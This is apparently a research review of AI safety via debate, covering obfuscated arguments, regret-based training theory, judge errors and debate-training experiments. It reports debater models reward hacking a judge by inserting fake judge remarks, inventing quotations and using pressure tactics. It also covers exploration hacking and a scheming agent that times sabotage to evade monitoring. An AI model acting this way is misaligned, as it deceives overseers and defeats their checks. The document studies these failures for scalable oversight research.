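Barnes was less certain about this in 2025, and thought the debaters in the experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Barnes also thought it was easy to find things a model could know without having a compact, stable argument for them, and cited Christiano's example of translation learned without supervision. But Barnes said such cases might be relatively rare.

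Neither side had counted how many questions have stable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work doesn't resolve whether most do in practice. The exchange turned to how researchers might find out. Irving agreed with Barnes that later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscation, and said that the UK's AI Security Institute, where Irving works, hoped to run more debates with people and build datasets that test for it. Barnes wanted well-trained judges and a demanding standard of success. An experiment that only has to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

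Pfau proposed a dataset of questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present another correct proof, so the debaters would have to argue about which proof is clearer or more natural. Pfau chose this as a stand-in for research advice, and admitted that it is unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

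### When Bob could have found the flaw

Barnes also hoped for a different kind of protocol, one that could tell whether the debaters would be able to find a flaw in an argument if there was one. They would be able to find a flaw in a proof that a primality test works, because they understand the mathematics well enough to judge each lemma quickly, but not in an argument that a large number has no factors in a given range. If a judge could tell these cases apart, the proof would deserve trust even though every step has to be right.

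The lower bound doesn't rule this out if Bob can judge a lemma directly, without gathering human answers about all of its parts. Convincing the judge is harder. Barnes and Christiano give three reasons an honest debater can fail to persuade a judge that the opponent would have found any flaw. That claim may be false, the debater may not know whether it is true, or the debater may know it only through an intuition built up from many examples.

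Barnes has also suggested studying when obfuscation is possible. To obfuscate, a liar has to spread the chance of error over many end points. That is easy when the argument is about the factors of a number, but Barnes thinks it plausible that in many other cases it is hard and people could know this. Judges could then trust a fragile argument in those cases, because a liar couldn't have produced a convincing imitation.

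### Redundant evidence

In the 2025 theorem that they later dropped, Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to use majority voting to make fragile arguments stable. They replaced each question put to a person with several questions about separate pieces of evidence, took the majority answer, and repeated the voting at every level of the argument.

Voting greatly reduces scattered mistakes. Suppose an argument has ten steps that must all be right, and human judgment of each step is wrong 5% of the time. At least one judgment is wrong in 40% of cases. Taking a majority vote over three independent pieces of evidence for each step reduces that to 7%.

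But a liar can concentrate on a single vote, as with the panels of lawyers judging a contract. Under the corrected definition of stability, the ten-step argument has a sensitivity of 10. Adding a three-way vote to each step raises it to 15, and using 99 pieces of evidence per step raises it to 19.8. So adding votes makes the conclusion more reliable but doesn't make a lie easier to catch.

Redundancy helps more if it replaces the chain of steps. In the dispute about water squirting from two pipes, a derivation from physical principles might need ten correct steps. If nine separate measurements all gave the same result and Alice rested her claim on a majority of them, the sensitivity would be only 1.8. This works for questions that people can test directly in several ways, and it would probably have been a better tactic in the 2020 debates.

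The evidence also has to be independent. The 2025 theorem required each piece to be right with high probability, whatever the answers to the pieces supporting other questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that no number of questions to the oracle can establish this, because it takes some knowledge of how the evidence came about. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a person could accurately judge if just three pieces of evidence were independent.

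A mistake about whether the evidence is independent can make the protocol unsafe, although a lack of stability can't. Voting changes the debaters' question from whether the claim is true to whether most of the evidence supports it. If nine measurements share a faulty instrument, an honest answer about what most of them support can be wrong about the claim itself, and the protocol will reward that answer. Debaters could argue about whether the evidence is independent, but that is another informal claim, which needs its own stable argument.

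### Leaving proofs to a computer

In the corrected version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice could support mathematical sub-claims with proofs in Lean, which a computer can check completely, and that the debate could deal only with the fuzzy claims that need human judgment.

Checking derivations by computer removes the most fragile parts of many arguments. Suppose a claim depends on five judgments about the world and a derivation with 1,000 steps, all of which must be right. The sensitivity is 1,005, and the sampling protocol would need about 4,600 runs to catch a lie with 99% probability. If a computer checks the derivation, the debaters have to settle only the five judgments and a sixth: whether the formal statement matches the claim used in the informal argument. The sensitivity drops to 6 and the number of runs to 26. The lower bound doesn't rule out this reduction,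 because the rules of a formal proof can be inspected in a way that human judgment can't.

Alice has to write out the whole formal proof, so she does the work of a long derivation, as in doubly-efficient debate. Formal proof can also help with software when someone can state precisely what a program must do. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that Alice provide enough tests to make it likely that the program works even if Bob doubts each one. Tests are redundant evidence and suit ordinary bugs, but one untested input can still make a program insecure, and a proof can rule that input out. The contract and the research review remain conjunctive or close in places where no formal statement exists, and neither remedy helps with those arguments.

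## Whether learning algorithms find the honest strategy

Even where a stable argument exists, Alice has to learn to find and defend it. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues justified training by self-play by arguing that the honest side has an efficient strategy with the larger expected payoff. Lechner and colleagues object that this leaves out learning. The theorems describe how a debater who already understands the judge should play, but a model in training has to work out the judge's standard from verdicts. Lechner and colleagues also suspect that AI systems will surpass people less through computing power than through facts they have learned, as AlphaFold did in predicting protein structures. If so, what debaters can learn matters more than what they could compute with unlimited resources.

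### Repeated play with too many arguments to list

The positive results concern two players who play the same game many times and adjust as they go. A player's external regret after $T$ rounds is how much more payoff the player would have earned by playing the best single action in every round against the opponent's actual moves.

In a zero-sum game, low regret on both sides leads to an equilibrium. Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be Alice's and Bob's regrets, and let each player's average strategy be a random draw from everything that player did over the $T$ rounds. Against Bob's average strategy, no action earns Alice more than her actual average payoff plus $R_A/T$. Her own average strategy earns at least her actual average payoff minus $R_B/T$, whatever Bob plays, because no single action would have served him much better. By switching strategies she can therefore gain at most

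$$\alpha=\frac{R_A+R_B}{T},$$

and the same limit holds for Bob.

Only the average of each player's strategies over training comes close to equilibrium. In the three-step game, Alice and Bob could keep switching steps in response to each other forever, while the average probability each gives to each step approaches one third. A developer who wanted the equilibrium strategy would have to save versions of the model throughout training and pick one at random for each debate.

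Standard low-regret algorithms keep a weight for every action, which is infeasible when an action is a whole argument, because there are $2^n$ messages of $n$ bits. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore lets each player call an optimisation oracle, which is separate from the human-judgment oracle. This oracle returns the action that would have earned the most against the opponent's past moves. In practice, a language model would have to act as the optimisation oracle by searching for the best argument.

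Playing the oracle's answer every time doesn't work. If Bob always checks the step where Alice has most often put the flaw, Alice can predict this, put it elsewhere and win every round, even though Bob could have won at least a third of the rounds by checking one fixed step throughout. Bob becomes hard to predict if he uses a "smooth" oracle, which adds random noise to each action's past total before choosing the best. With this oracle, follow-the-perturbed-leader makes one call per round and keeps expected external regret over $T$ rounds to about $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, where $N$ is the number of actions. If the oracle doesn't add noise, an earlier lower bound rules out any efficient algorithm with regret much below $\sqrt N$ in general.

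Up to a constant, $\alpha$ is then $\sqrt{\ln N/T}$. If each player has $2^{1000}$ strategies, reaching $\alpha=0.01$ takes about 7 million rounds. The sampling protocol needs a much smaller $\alpha$, because with $\rho^d=64$ its single-run bound allows Alice to be wrong on up to a fraction $128\alpha$ of questions. Limiting wrong answers to 1% therefore takes about 110 billion rounds. This calculation doesn't use any structure in the game, and a model that generalises from one argument to similar ones may learn much faster.

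In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) assume that a small, unknown set of $r$ actions beats all others whatever the opponent does, as grammatical sentences beat gibberish. Their algorithm builds a list of best replies, which always come from this set, and runs a standard learner on that short list, so the computing time per round doesn't depend on $N$.

The algorithm also keeps swap regret low. Swap regret is a stricter measure, the most a player could have gained by following a rule such as "whenever you used argument 5, use argument 9 instead". It grows as $\sqrt{Tr^3\log r}$, so with 100 worthwhile arguments it takes about 460 million rounds, ignoring constants, to bring the average swap regret per round down to 0.1. If no good set exists, the algorithm still keeps external regret to about $\sqrt{T\log N}$.

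This is a smaller advance for debate than it may seem, because low external regret already leads to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, and the good set need not be honest. Well-written false arguments and obfuscated arguments also beat gibberish. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that their condition on the good set may be restrictive and leave a version for large language models to future work.

Both papers count a call to the optimisation oracle as one unit of time, which leaves out how long the hardest part of the problem takes. In the factoring debate, for example, Bob's oracle would have to factor large numbers. Lechner and colleagues point out two further assumptions: the payoffs are fixed, so the debaters never have to learn the judge's standard, and the equilibrium answer is correct. The protocols in the earlier sections justify the second assumption, each under its own conditions.

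A capable model might also hold back good replies on purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* calls this exploration hacking, where a model avoids strategies that would earn high reward so that training won't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use certain counterarguments that he doesn't want people to know about. The sketch therefore requires evidence that the models are not passing up much reward, but says nobody yet knows how to get it. One of its ideas is to take the best of many samples from a trusted model and use them to estimate how much reward further exploration should find.

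### Learning an unknown judge

Lechner and colleagues drop the assumption that the debaters know the judge's standard. In each of $T$ debates, Alice proposes a label for a question, the two debaters exchange arguments, and the judge announces a label. Alice wins if the judge's label matches hers, and otherwise Bob wins. The debaters have a list of possible judges but don't know which one they face. For each possible judge, exactly one label per question has a defence that Bob can't overturn, and that label is the right answer. Nobody tells the debaters whether Alice's label was right, and the paper measures success by how often she proposes a wrong one.

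The smallest interesting case has one question, two labels and two arguments, both numbered 0 and 1. One of the arguments is decisive. If Alice uses it, the judge announces the right answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the other argument, the judge announces whichever label Bob names. There are four possible judges, because either label may be right and either argument may be decisive. Suppose the right answer is 1 and the decisive argument is 0:

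| Alice's label | Alice's argument | Verdict if Bob names 0 | Verdict if Bob names 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (decisive) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 (decisive) | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Alice starts with a random combination of label and argument and keeps it as long as she wins. When she loses, she discards it and picks another at random from the rest. The correct combination never loses, so she loses at most three times. Against the strongest possible Bob she loses 1.5 times on average, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

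Suppose Bob always names the label that Alice has just proposed. If she starts with label 0 and argument 1, the judge follows Bob and announces 0. Alice wins, so she has no reason to change, and she gives the wrong answer in all $T$ rounds. She starts this way a quarter of the time, so she makes at least $T/4$ mistakes on average. The average is actually about $T/3$, because she sometimes reaches the same combination after losing once. Even so, she loses an average of only 0.25 rounds in the whole series.

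This Bob minimises his worst-case loss, even though he seems to be losing on purpose. Against an Alice who always gives the right label with the decisive argument, every Bob loses all $T$ rounds. That is the largest possible loss, so every Bob has the same worst-case loss and all of them are optimal by this standard. The same is true for any list of possible judges.

### Counting only the rounds Bob could have won

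Lechner and colleagues fix this by not counting the rounds that no Bob could have won. They call a round irrefutable if Alice gives the right label and defends it with arguments that no reply can overturn. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the numbers of rounds that Alice and Bob lose, and $U$ the number of irrefutable rounds. Bob's regret is

$$R_B=L_B-U.$$

Alice's regret $R_A$ equals $L_A$, because an Alice who knew the judge would never lose. (Here regret compares a debater with the best possible play in every round, instead of with the best single action.)

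If $W$ is the number of rounds in which Alice gives a wrong answer, then $W\le R_A+R_B$. Alice is right in every irrefutable round, so $W\le T-U$. Exactly one debater loses each round, so $T=L_A+L_B$. Therefore

$$W\le L_A+L_B-U=R_A+R_B.$$

In the example, a Bob with no regret names the label that Alice didn't propose. He wins unless her combination is irrefutable, so each of her three unsuccessful combinations fails as soon as she tries it. She loses 1.5 times on average, however long the series. She makes only one mistake on average, because one of the three unsuccessful combinations has the right label.

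The contrast between $T/4$ and 1.5 is less worrying for actual training than it sounds, because reinforcement learning rewards Bob for beating the Alice he meets rather than optimising his worst case. For a given series of moves by Alice, $U$ is fixed, so each extra round Bob wins lowers his regret by one. An ordinary reward for winning should therefore train him out of repeating her label.

The example is more useful as a warning against judging a debate by Alice's win rate. In prover–estimator debate, too, an Alice who was always wrong could earn the honest payoff if Bob believed everything. Measuring Bob's regret would show that he was playing badly, but developers generally can't measure it because they would need the right answers to count the irrefutable rounds.

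### Opposed and cooperating debaters

Minimizing regret can fail as a goal too. In a second example, each question is either one special question or a whole number. On the special question, the judge announces the right answer whatever the debaters argue. For every number, the right answer is 0, but only one of two arguments is decisive, and which one varies unpredictably from number to number. If Alice picks the other argument, the judge again follows Bob.

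Two debaters who cooperate to avoid mistakes make at most one here, because they answer 0 for every number and learn the answer to the special question from the first verdict on it.

When Alice competes with Bob, she may lose half her rounds. If every round brings a new number, she can only guess which argument is decisive, so no strategy has a worst-case regret below $T/2$. But if Alice ignores all earlier verdicts and guesses the answer to the special question each time, her worst-case regret is still $T/2$, so this strategy counts as optimal. If the special question comes up in every round, she gives the wrong answer $T/2$ times on average, even though Bob has no regret.

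Lechner and colleagues present this as a case where opposed debaters fail and cooperating ones succeed, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A competing Alice who remembers the verdict on the special question makes at most one mistake, yet has the same worst-case regret. Competition doesn't stop her from learning, but worst-case regret doesn't reflect that learning. Worst-case loss had the same defect when it ranked every Bob equally.

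They suggest that training cooperating agents may be a promising and neglected approach. But developers see only the judge's verdicts, so they can't reward the agents directly for being right. If they reward both debaters whenever the judge agrees with Alice, Bob does best by repeating her label, which leads to the results already described. The cooperative theorems therefore show how much debaters can learn from verdicts if they already aim to answer correctly. Developers use competition because they can't assume debaters have that aim.

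For cooperating debaters who don't randomise, Lechner and colleagues determine exactly how many mistakes are unavoidable. This number, the debate learning dimension $D$, is the most mistakes an adversary can force by choosing the questions and verdicts, as long as some judge on the list could have given those verdicts. The best learner makes at most $D$ mistakes by choosing each label and argument to minimise the largest total number of mistakes it could end up with. Because it never finds out which of its answers were right, it has to keep a separate count of past mistakes for every answer key that is still possible. In the example with the special question, $D$ is 1.

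### When the judge is wrong

So far the judge has always applied the same standard correctly. An example with one yes-or-no question and $4D$ possible arguments shows what errors do. Either the answer is no and the judge always says no, or the answer is yes and one unknown argument convinces the judge of it, whichever debater presents it. Cooperating debaters can test two arguments per round, and therefore all of them in $2D$ rounds. If they alternate between answering yes and no during those rounds, they make $D$ mistakes. With 20 arguments, they need ten rounds and make five mistakes.

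Now suppose the judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts, timed to do the most damage, by rejecting the convincing argument the first $k$ times someone presents it. The debaters then have to try each argument $k+1$ times before they can rule it out, so they take $2D(k+1)$ rounds and make $D(k+1)$ mistakes. With 20 arguments and ten wrong verdicts, they make 55 mistakes instead of five. Lechner and colleagues prove that every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to $kD$ in this example.

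They also give a randomised method that makes at most $16kD$ mistakes on average for any list of judges with dimension $D$. It runs $4k$ copies of the best learner and answers with their majority vote. In each round, one randomly chosen copy selects the arguments and receives the verdict. The $k$ wrong verdicts reach at most $k$ copies, so at least three quarters never receive one.

Ordinary online learning copes much better with errors. There, the learner sees a label for each question after answering it. If $k$ of the labels are wrong, the best methods make at most

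$$k+O\!\left(\sqrt{kL}+L\right)$$

mistakes, where $L$ is the Littlestone dimension, the counterpart of $D$. With 100 errors and a dimension of 10, this is about 140 mistakes if we ignore constants, compared with something on the order of 1,000 for debate. In a long series, the ordinary learner's error rate falls towards the rate of wrong labels, while that of the debaters can stay many times higher than the rate of wrong verdicts. The ordinary learner gets a label every time, but in the example with $4D$ arguments a verdict is informative only when someone presents the one that matters, and an adversary can corrupt exactly those verdicts.

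Random errors can also prevent learning, but only if they are frequent. In another example, every question has the same right answer, but on each new question one of the four possible pairs of arguments misleads the judge. Debaters who choose their arguments at random get a correct verdict three quarters of the time. If they answer each question with the majority of past verdicts, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions there are.

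If the judge is also wrong in a random third of rounds, verdicts are correct with probability $\tfrac23\times\tfrac34=\tfrac12$. The verdicts then contain no information, and the debaters are wrong half the time. An ordinary learner would still see two correct labels for every wrong one. If the judge erred in only a tenth of rounds, verdicts would be correct 67.5% of the time and the majority method would still work.

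The damage from a rare error therefore depends on where it occurs, and there is reason to expect errors where they do a lot of damage. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation leaves mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

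### Systematic human error

The theorems for doubly-efficient debate cover cases where people disagree, but not cases where they are reliably wrong about a question that decides the outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked in 2023 whether debate could still work if the human-judgment oracle gave wrong answers to some questions, either an arbitrary set of limited size or a random one. A positive result for arbitrary sets would have to exclude some procedures. For example, if lawyers reliably approve one bad clause in a 2,000-clause contract, a judge who can consult only those lawyers cannot tell that the contract is bad. A procedure that decides by majority vote could still give the right result despite the same error if the margin were wide.

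In May 2025, Irving proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then replace the human answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up at most $\varepsilon$ of the distribution. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every set of errors up to that size.

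Bob's set can be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, named Cliff, and asking Cliff, one question at a time, whether to reject the human answer. Sampling questions from the distribution would show whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff would need to have thought out much of the debate in advance, and Irving is unsure what the protocol guarantees when debaters have limited computing power.

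The choice of question distribution is also a problem. People might be right about 99% of the questions they are normally asked, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards strange questions from the other 1%. Developers can see which questions the debaters reach, but would still have to assume that people answer them well.

A very broad distribution causes the opposite problem, as a commenter on the post noticed, because the evidence on any one topic is a tiny part of the whole. If the distribution covers a million equally likely questions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01%, Bob can replace 100 human answers, which is enough to reverse the verdict on all 99 papers that support one of Alice's claims.

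It is also unclear how to measure $\varepsilon$ for questions without known answers. A reply to the post suggests spending more on expert teams to check a sample. It also suggests raising $\varepsilon$ until the protocol stops being useful and then lowering it a little. The second approach would set $\varepsilon$ by how much protection the protocol can give while staying useful, which may be less than human error requires.

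### What a fixed Bob changes

If developers run the honest Bob as a program in Li and colleagues' sampling protocol, Alice faces a one-player problem. Each of her strategies has a fixed chance of winning on a given question, so she doesn't have to adapt to a changing opponent. Developers can also use the latest version of Alice instead of an average over past versions. Li and colleagues suggest that dominant strategies are easier to train for, which they have not tested, and the suggestion is most plausible in this setting.

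A fixed Bob also prevents the failure in the two-label example. He only picks sub-claims and never tells the judge which answer to give, so he can't persuade the judge to accept Alice's mistake. When a run reaches its last question, Alice receives a person's answer to it as feedback, as in ordinary supervised learning.

A lie may make the debater lose only once in about $\rho^d$ runs, and even then she can't tell from the loss which statements to change. If a person contradicts her last answer, that answer was wrong by the judge's standard, but her claims higher up may have been right.

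If an honest Alice never lost, a single loss would still be clear evidence. Suppose instead that human errors and her own slips make her lose 5% of runs, and that a lie adds an independent $\rho^{-d}$ chance of losing. To tell honest play from lying, training then has to detect a small difference between two loss rates. With $\rho=4$, the numbers of runs are:

| Depth $d$ | Chance that a lie costs Alice a run, at least | Runs to catch a liar with 99% probability if honest Alice never loses | Runs of each strategy to tell them apart if honest Alice loses 5% |
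|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 17 | 18 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 293 | about 2,000 |
| 6 | 1/4,096 | about 19,000 | about 7 million |

The last column gives the number of runs needed for the difference in loss rates to reach twice its standard error. This number grows roughly as $\rho^{2d}$ rather than $\rho^d$, because halving a small difference quadruples the number of samples needed to detect it. Each run uses at most one human answer, so the background error rate can have a larger effect than the protocol's guarantee on how many human answers training needs.

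Rewarding Alice for whole matches makes each reward more informative but doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, because a match at depth 3 takes 293 runs to produce one result. A shallower tree strengthens the signal, but people then have to answer harder questions at the end.

Adding runs with a trained Bob could give Alice clearer feedback, but her reward would again depend on how well he had learned. If the program still played half the runs, Alice would lose at least one run in 128 on average by lying about the main question at depth 3, even if the trained Bob had learned nothing.

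## What happens when debaters are trained

Few experiments have trained debaters on a game that a theorem covers. Guan and Hou came closest, training small language models to play a version of prover–estimator debate. In most other experiments, debaters exchange free-form arguments before a judge model. The results show how competition affects trained models, but they can't confirm or refute a theorem's guarantee.

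### An attempt at prover–estimator debate

Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Alice defended a proposed answer by splitting it into sub-claims, Bob gave each sub-claim a probability, and Alice chose which one to pursue. Two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human at the end. Alice and Bob started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and later runs used versions with three and eight billion.

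Over 100 rounds of training, Alice's behaviour barely moved away from the original model's, and her average reward was mostly negative. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate after training, Bob's estimates were near 50% at every level, even though he could read the passage. Alice's sub-claims in that debate had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't lead to strategies that models can learn through this kind of training, and they call the failure structural rather than a result of small scale. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because a model that barely changes during training hasn't learned a bad strategy from the incentives, or much of anything else. Weak models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts could each explain the lack of learning, and Guan and Hou list all three as limitations. They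 also had no test for obfuscated arguments.

Guan and Hou's game differed from the theorem's in several ways. They published in June 2026, a month before Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the protocol, so they used the 2025 version. Bob could give each sub-claim a separate probability, whereas the corrected protocol needs a joint distribution. The payoffs also weren't zero-sum. Bob learned by comparing his estimates directly with the oracle's labels for the sub-claims, which should have been easier than learning from consistency payments and a single judgment per debate.

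The honesty theorem for prover–estimator debate concerns equilibria in which Bob plays close to his best reply. A Bob who answers "about 50%" to most questions isn't doing that. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether small models can reach the equilibrium, but not about how honest Alice would be there.

### Self-play with assigned sides

An earlier experiment had more success with a simpler game. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) also used QuALITY, but the judge saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model each defended an assigned answer, one right and one wrong. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. Training taught the debaters to prefer whichever of two speeches left the judge more confident in their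 side.

The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version before self-play. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although nobody had trained the debaters to improve it. When Arnesen and colleagues instead trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, accuracy didn't improve. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the model trained without an opponent quoted less and repeated itself more.

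Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. Averaged over training, the judge was right in 77% of debates, compared with 75% when it read speeches for both sides by models that never saw each other's arguments. Debates with one speech per side worked as well as debates with two. Most of the benefit therefore came from the judge seeing the evidence for both answers, not from debaters exposing each other's mistakes, the mechanism Irving and colleagues had in mind.

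This experiment doesn't test an equilibrium guarantee or a worst-case guarantee. One debater always had to defend the wrong answer, so the researchers couldn't observe whether training would lead a debater to choose the right answer.

Kirchner and colleagues also published an adversarial training method in 2024, a prover–verifier game that trains models to write solutions a small verifier can evaluate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this work aimed to make reasoning easier to follow rather than to make conclusions true.

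### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

The strongest evidence so far that debate training helps comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). Reward hacking is when a model learns to exploit errors in its reward instead of doing the task. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model provides that reward. One debater, Alice, solved competition-style maths problems, the other, Bob, wrote a short critique, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice and Bob. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself.

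Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge, and her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She inserted remarks that appeared to come from the judge or from an opponent, and by 60% of the way through training she did so in almost every solution. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. The best accuracy on new problems was:

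| Source of Alice's reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. The two-point difference is small and comes from only three runs without Bob and four with him. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse. This seems right, because on tasks without known answers, developers couldn't tell when to stop training before a collapse.

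The result depended on limiting Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that without a limit, Bob fooled the judge and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Even with the limit, he learned to use bold type and capitals, and to demand that the judge find a catastrophic flaw. When the researchers weakened the judge, he routinely invented quotations. With the weaker judge, letting Alice reply to his critique helped, though she also became more aggressive.

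Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a Bob who lies. They keep only Alice's first answer at deployment, and compare Bob to an attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. This is a reasonable aim for training, since completeness also requires an honest Alice to win against every Bob. But a free-form debate doesn't guarantee that the judge will recognise when Alice is right.

The experiment therefore tests neither kind of guarantee, although it includes a limited check for equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. After about 40% of training, neither player was clearly improving, and the two weren't visibly cycling through strategies. That is encouraging, since learners in zero-sum games can cycle forever. But nearby versions of Bob are likely to miss the same weaknesses in Alice, so the check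 can't rule out a very different Bob who would beat her.

### Whether Bob needs training too

In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, using an untrained Bob worked no better than having no Bob, and they conclude that he has to learn alongside Alice. But in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment found that an untrained Bob was usually enough.

Arcadia Alignment didn't update any models. For each question, it sampled 50 answers from Alice, 50 critiques of each answer from Bob and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then had a weaker model score every resulting debate. Picking the best-scoring of several samples imitates the effect of training. If $J(a,c)$ is the judge's score for answer $a$ after critique $c$, the ideal Alice solves

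$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c),$$

so she looks for the answer that survives the strongest critique. This is a Stackelberg game with Alice as leader, and the method pushes Bob towards a best reply to each answer. It therefore comes closer to testing equilibrium play than most experiments with trained models do, though only among the sampled messages.

On programming problems, Alice won more often but was right less often when her answers were selected by the judge's score alone. Adding a critique from Bob reversed this. But selecting Bob's most effective critiques instead of random ones made no measurable difference to Alice's accuracy. The main analysis covers only 28 questions across three kinds of task, so it could have missed a small benefit.

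The two findings may be compatible. Choosing the best of ten or twenty samples applies much less optimization pressure than full training, and it can't reveal a trick that Alice learns on one question and reuses on others. Such tricks matter because Kenton and colleagues found that the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. With full training, Alice might find a weakness in a fixed language model and exploit it on every question.

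The fixed Bob in Li and colleagues' sampling protocol has no such weakness, because their bound holds against every Alice.

### Human judges and model judges

The theorems treat human judgment as an oracle, while many experiments use a weaker model as the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human judges with weaker models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, not trained to debate, argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. The researchers recorded each judge's beliefs before the debate and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general view of the topic.

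Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while listening to a single advocate didn't help. Human judges did best when several voted and their votes were weighted, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

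The title overstates the contrast somewhat, because a model that starts at 85% has less to gain than people who start at 41%. The human accuracy of 57.6% on a choice between two statements is also far below what the theorems require of the people who settle the last question. These debates didn't narrow the dispute to one easy point, so people might do much better in a protocol that does. The debaters weren't trained and couldn't choose their side, so the study doesn't test an equilibrium guarantee or a worst-case one. It is relevant to whether developers can replace the human oracle with a weaker model, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect them to.

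### From a theorem to a safety argument

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what a developer would have to establish besides a theorem. Its example is an AI agent that does AI research inside an isolated data centre and might sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. The argument has four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, so the models play the game well.
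2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The agent stays as honest in deployment as it was in training.
4. The errors that remain can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The theorems mainly concern the second claim and prove only part of it. They connect the debate's verdict to the verdict people would reach by examining the whole tree of arguments. The developer must still show that this second verdict would be correct. It might be wrong if, for example, Alice exploits an ambiguous term, as one debater did with "the iceberg" in the OpenAI experiments. Cross-examination can penalise this, but prover–estimator debate doesn't.

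For the first claim, a theorem can show that capable models could reach an equilibrium with realistic amounts of computation. The developer also needs evidence that training has converged, and that it has converged to an equilibrium of the whole game rather than to a point where small changes no longer help but larger ones might. The sketch offers only weak evidence that training reaches such an equilibrium.

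For the third claim, the sketch proposes continuing training throughout deployment. Debates assess every answer and action, and developers regularly update the models. If the agent starts to behave differently in deployment, training can correct it, provided that the first few errors don't do serious harm.

The fourth claim therefore requires a setting where sabotage takes many bad actions. The agent works for, say, twelve hours, and then the developer resets the data centre. A checking model debates the agent's final paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time.

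Whether a guarantee is average-case or worst-case matters a great deal. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each period between resets, at most 1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions in one period. If bad actions were independent, 30 or more would occur in fewer than one in a million periods. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in two periods out of three and take 30 bad actions in the third. Its average rate of bad actions would still be 1%, but its sabotage would succeed in a third of periods.

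Suppose instead that the honest Bob of the sampling protocol debates every action, with enough runs to have a 99% chance of exposing each bad one, regardless of what happened earlier. Saving up errors no longer helps the agent. Even if all 1,000 actions were bad, the chance that 30 or more would escape is below one in a million. With $\rho=4$ and three rounds, this takes up to 293 judgments per action, or 293,000 between resets. The judgments must also be correct, and Bob must be able to debate each action before it does harm.

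### A winning strategy that nobody plays

The 99% figure holds only if Bob plays the honest strategy. If training produces a Bob who plays differently, Alice's lies may get through. The theorem would still be true, because an honest Bob would have caught her. Likewise, a proof that an honest Alice would win doesn't guarantee that training will make Alice honest.

Telling a model to play the honest strategy doesn't ensure that it will keep doing so during training. Kenton and colleagues instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions and to criticise only serious mistakes. Early in training he often conceded. Because he got more reward when the judge rejected Alice's answer, he later almost never conceded, and he ended up behaving just like a Bob instructed to attack.

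The problem disappears if developers run the sampling protocol's Bob as a program. But in doubly-efficient debate, Bob has to predict human answers. A model has to learn to do this, and training may fail to teach it.

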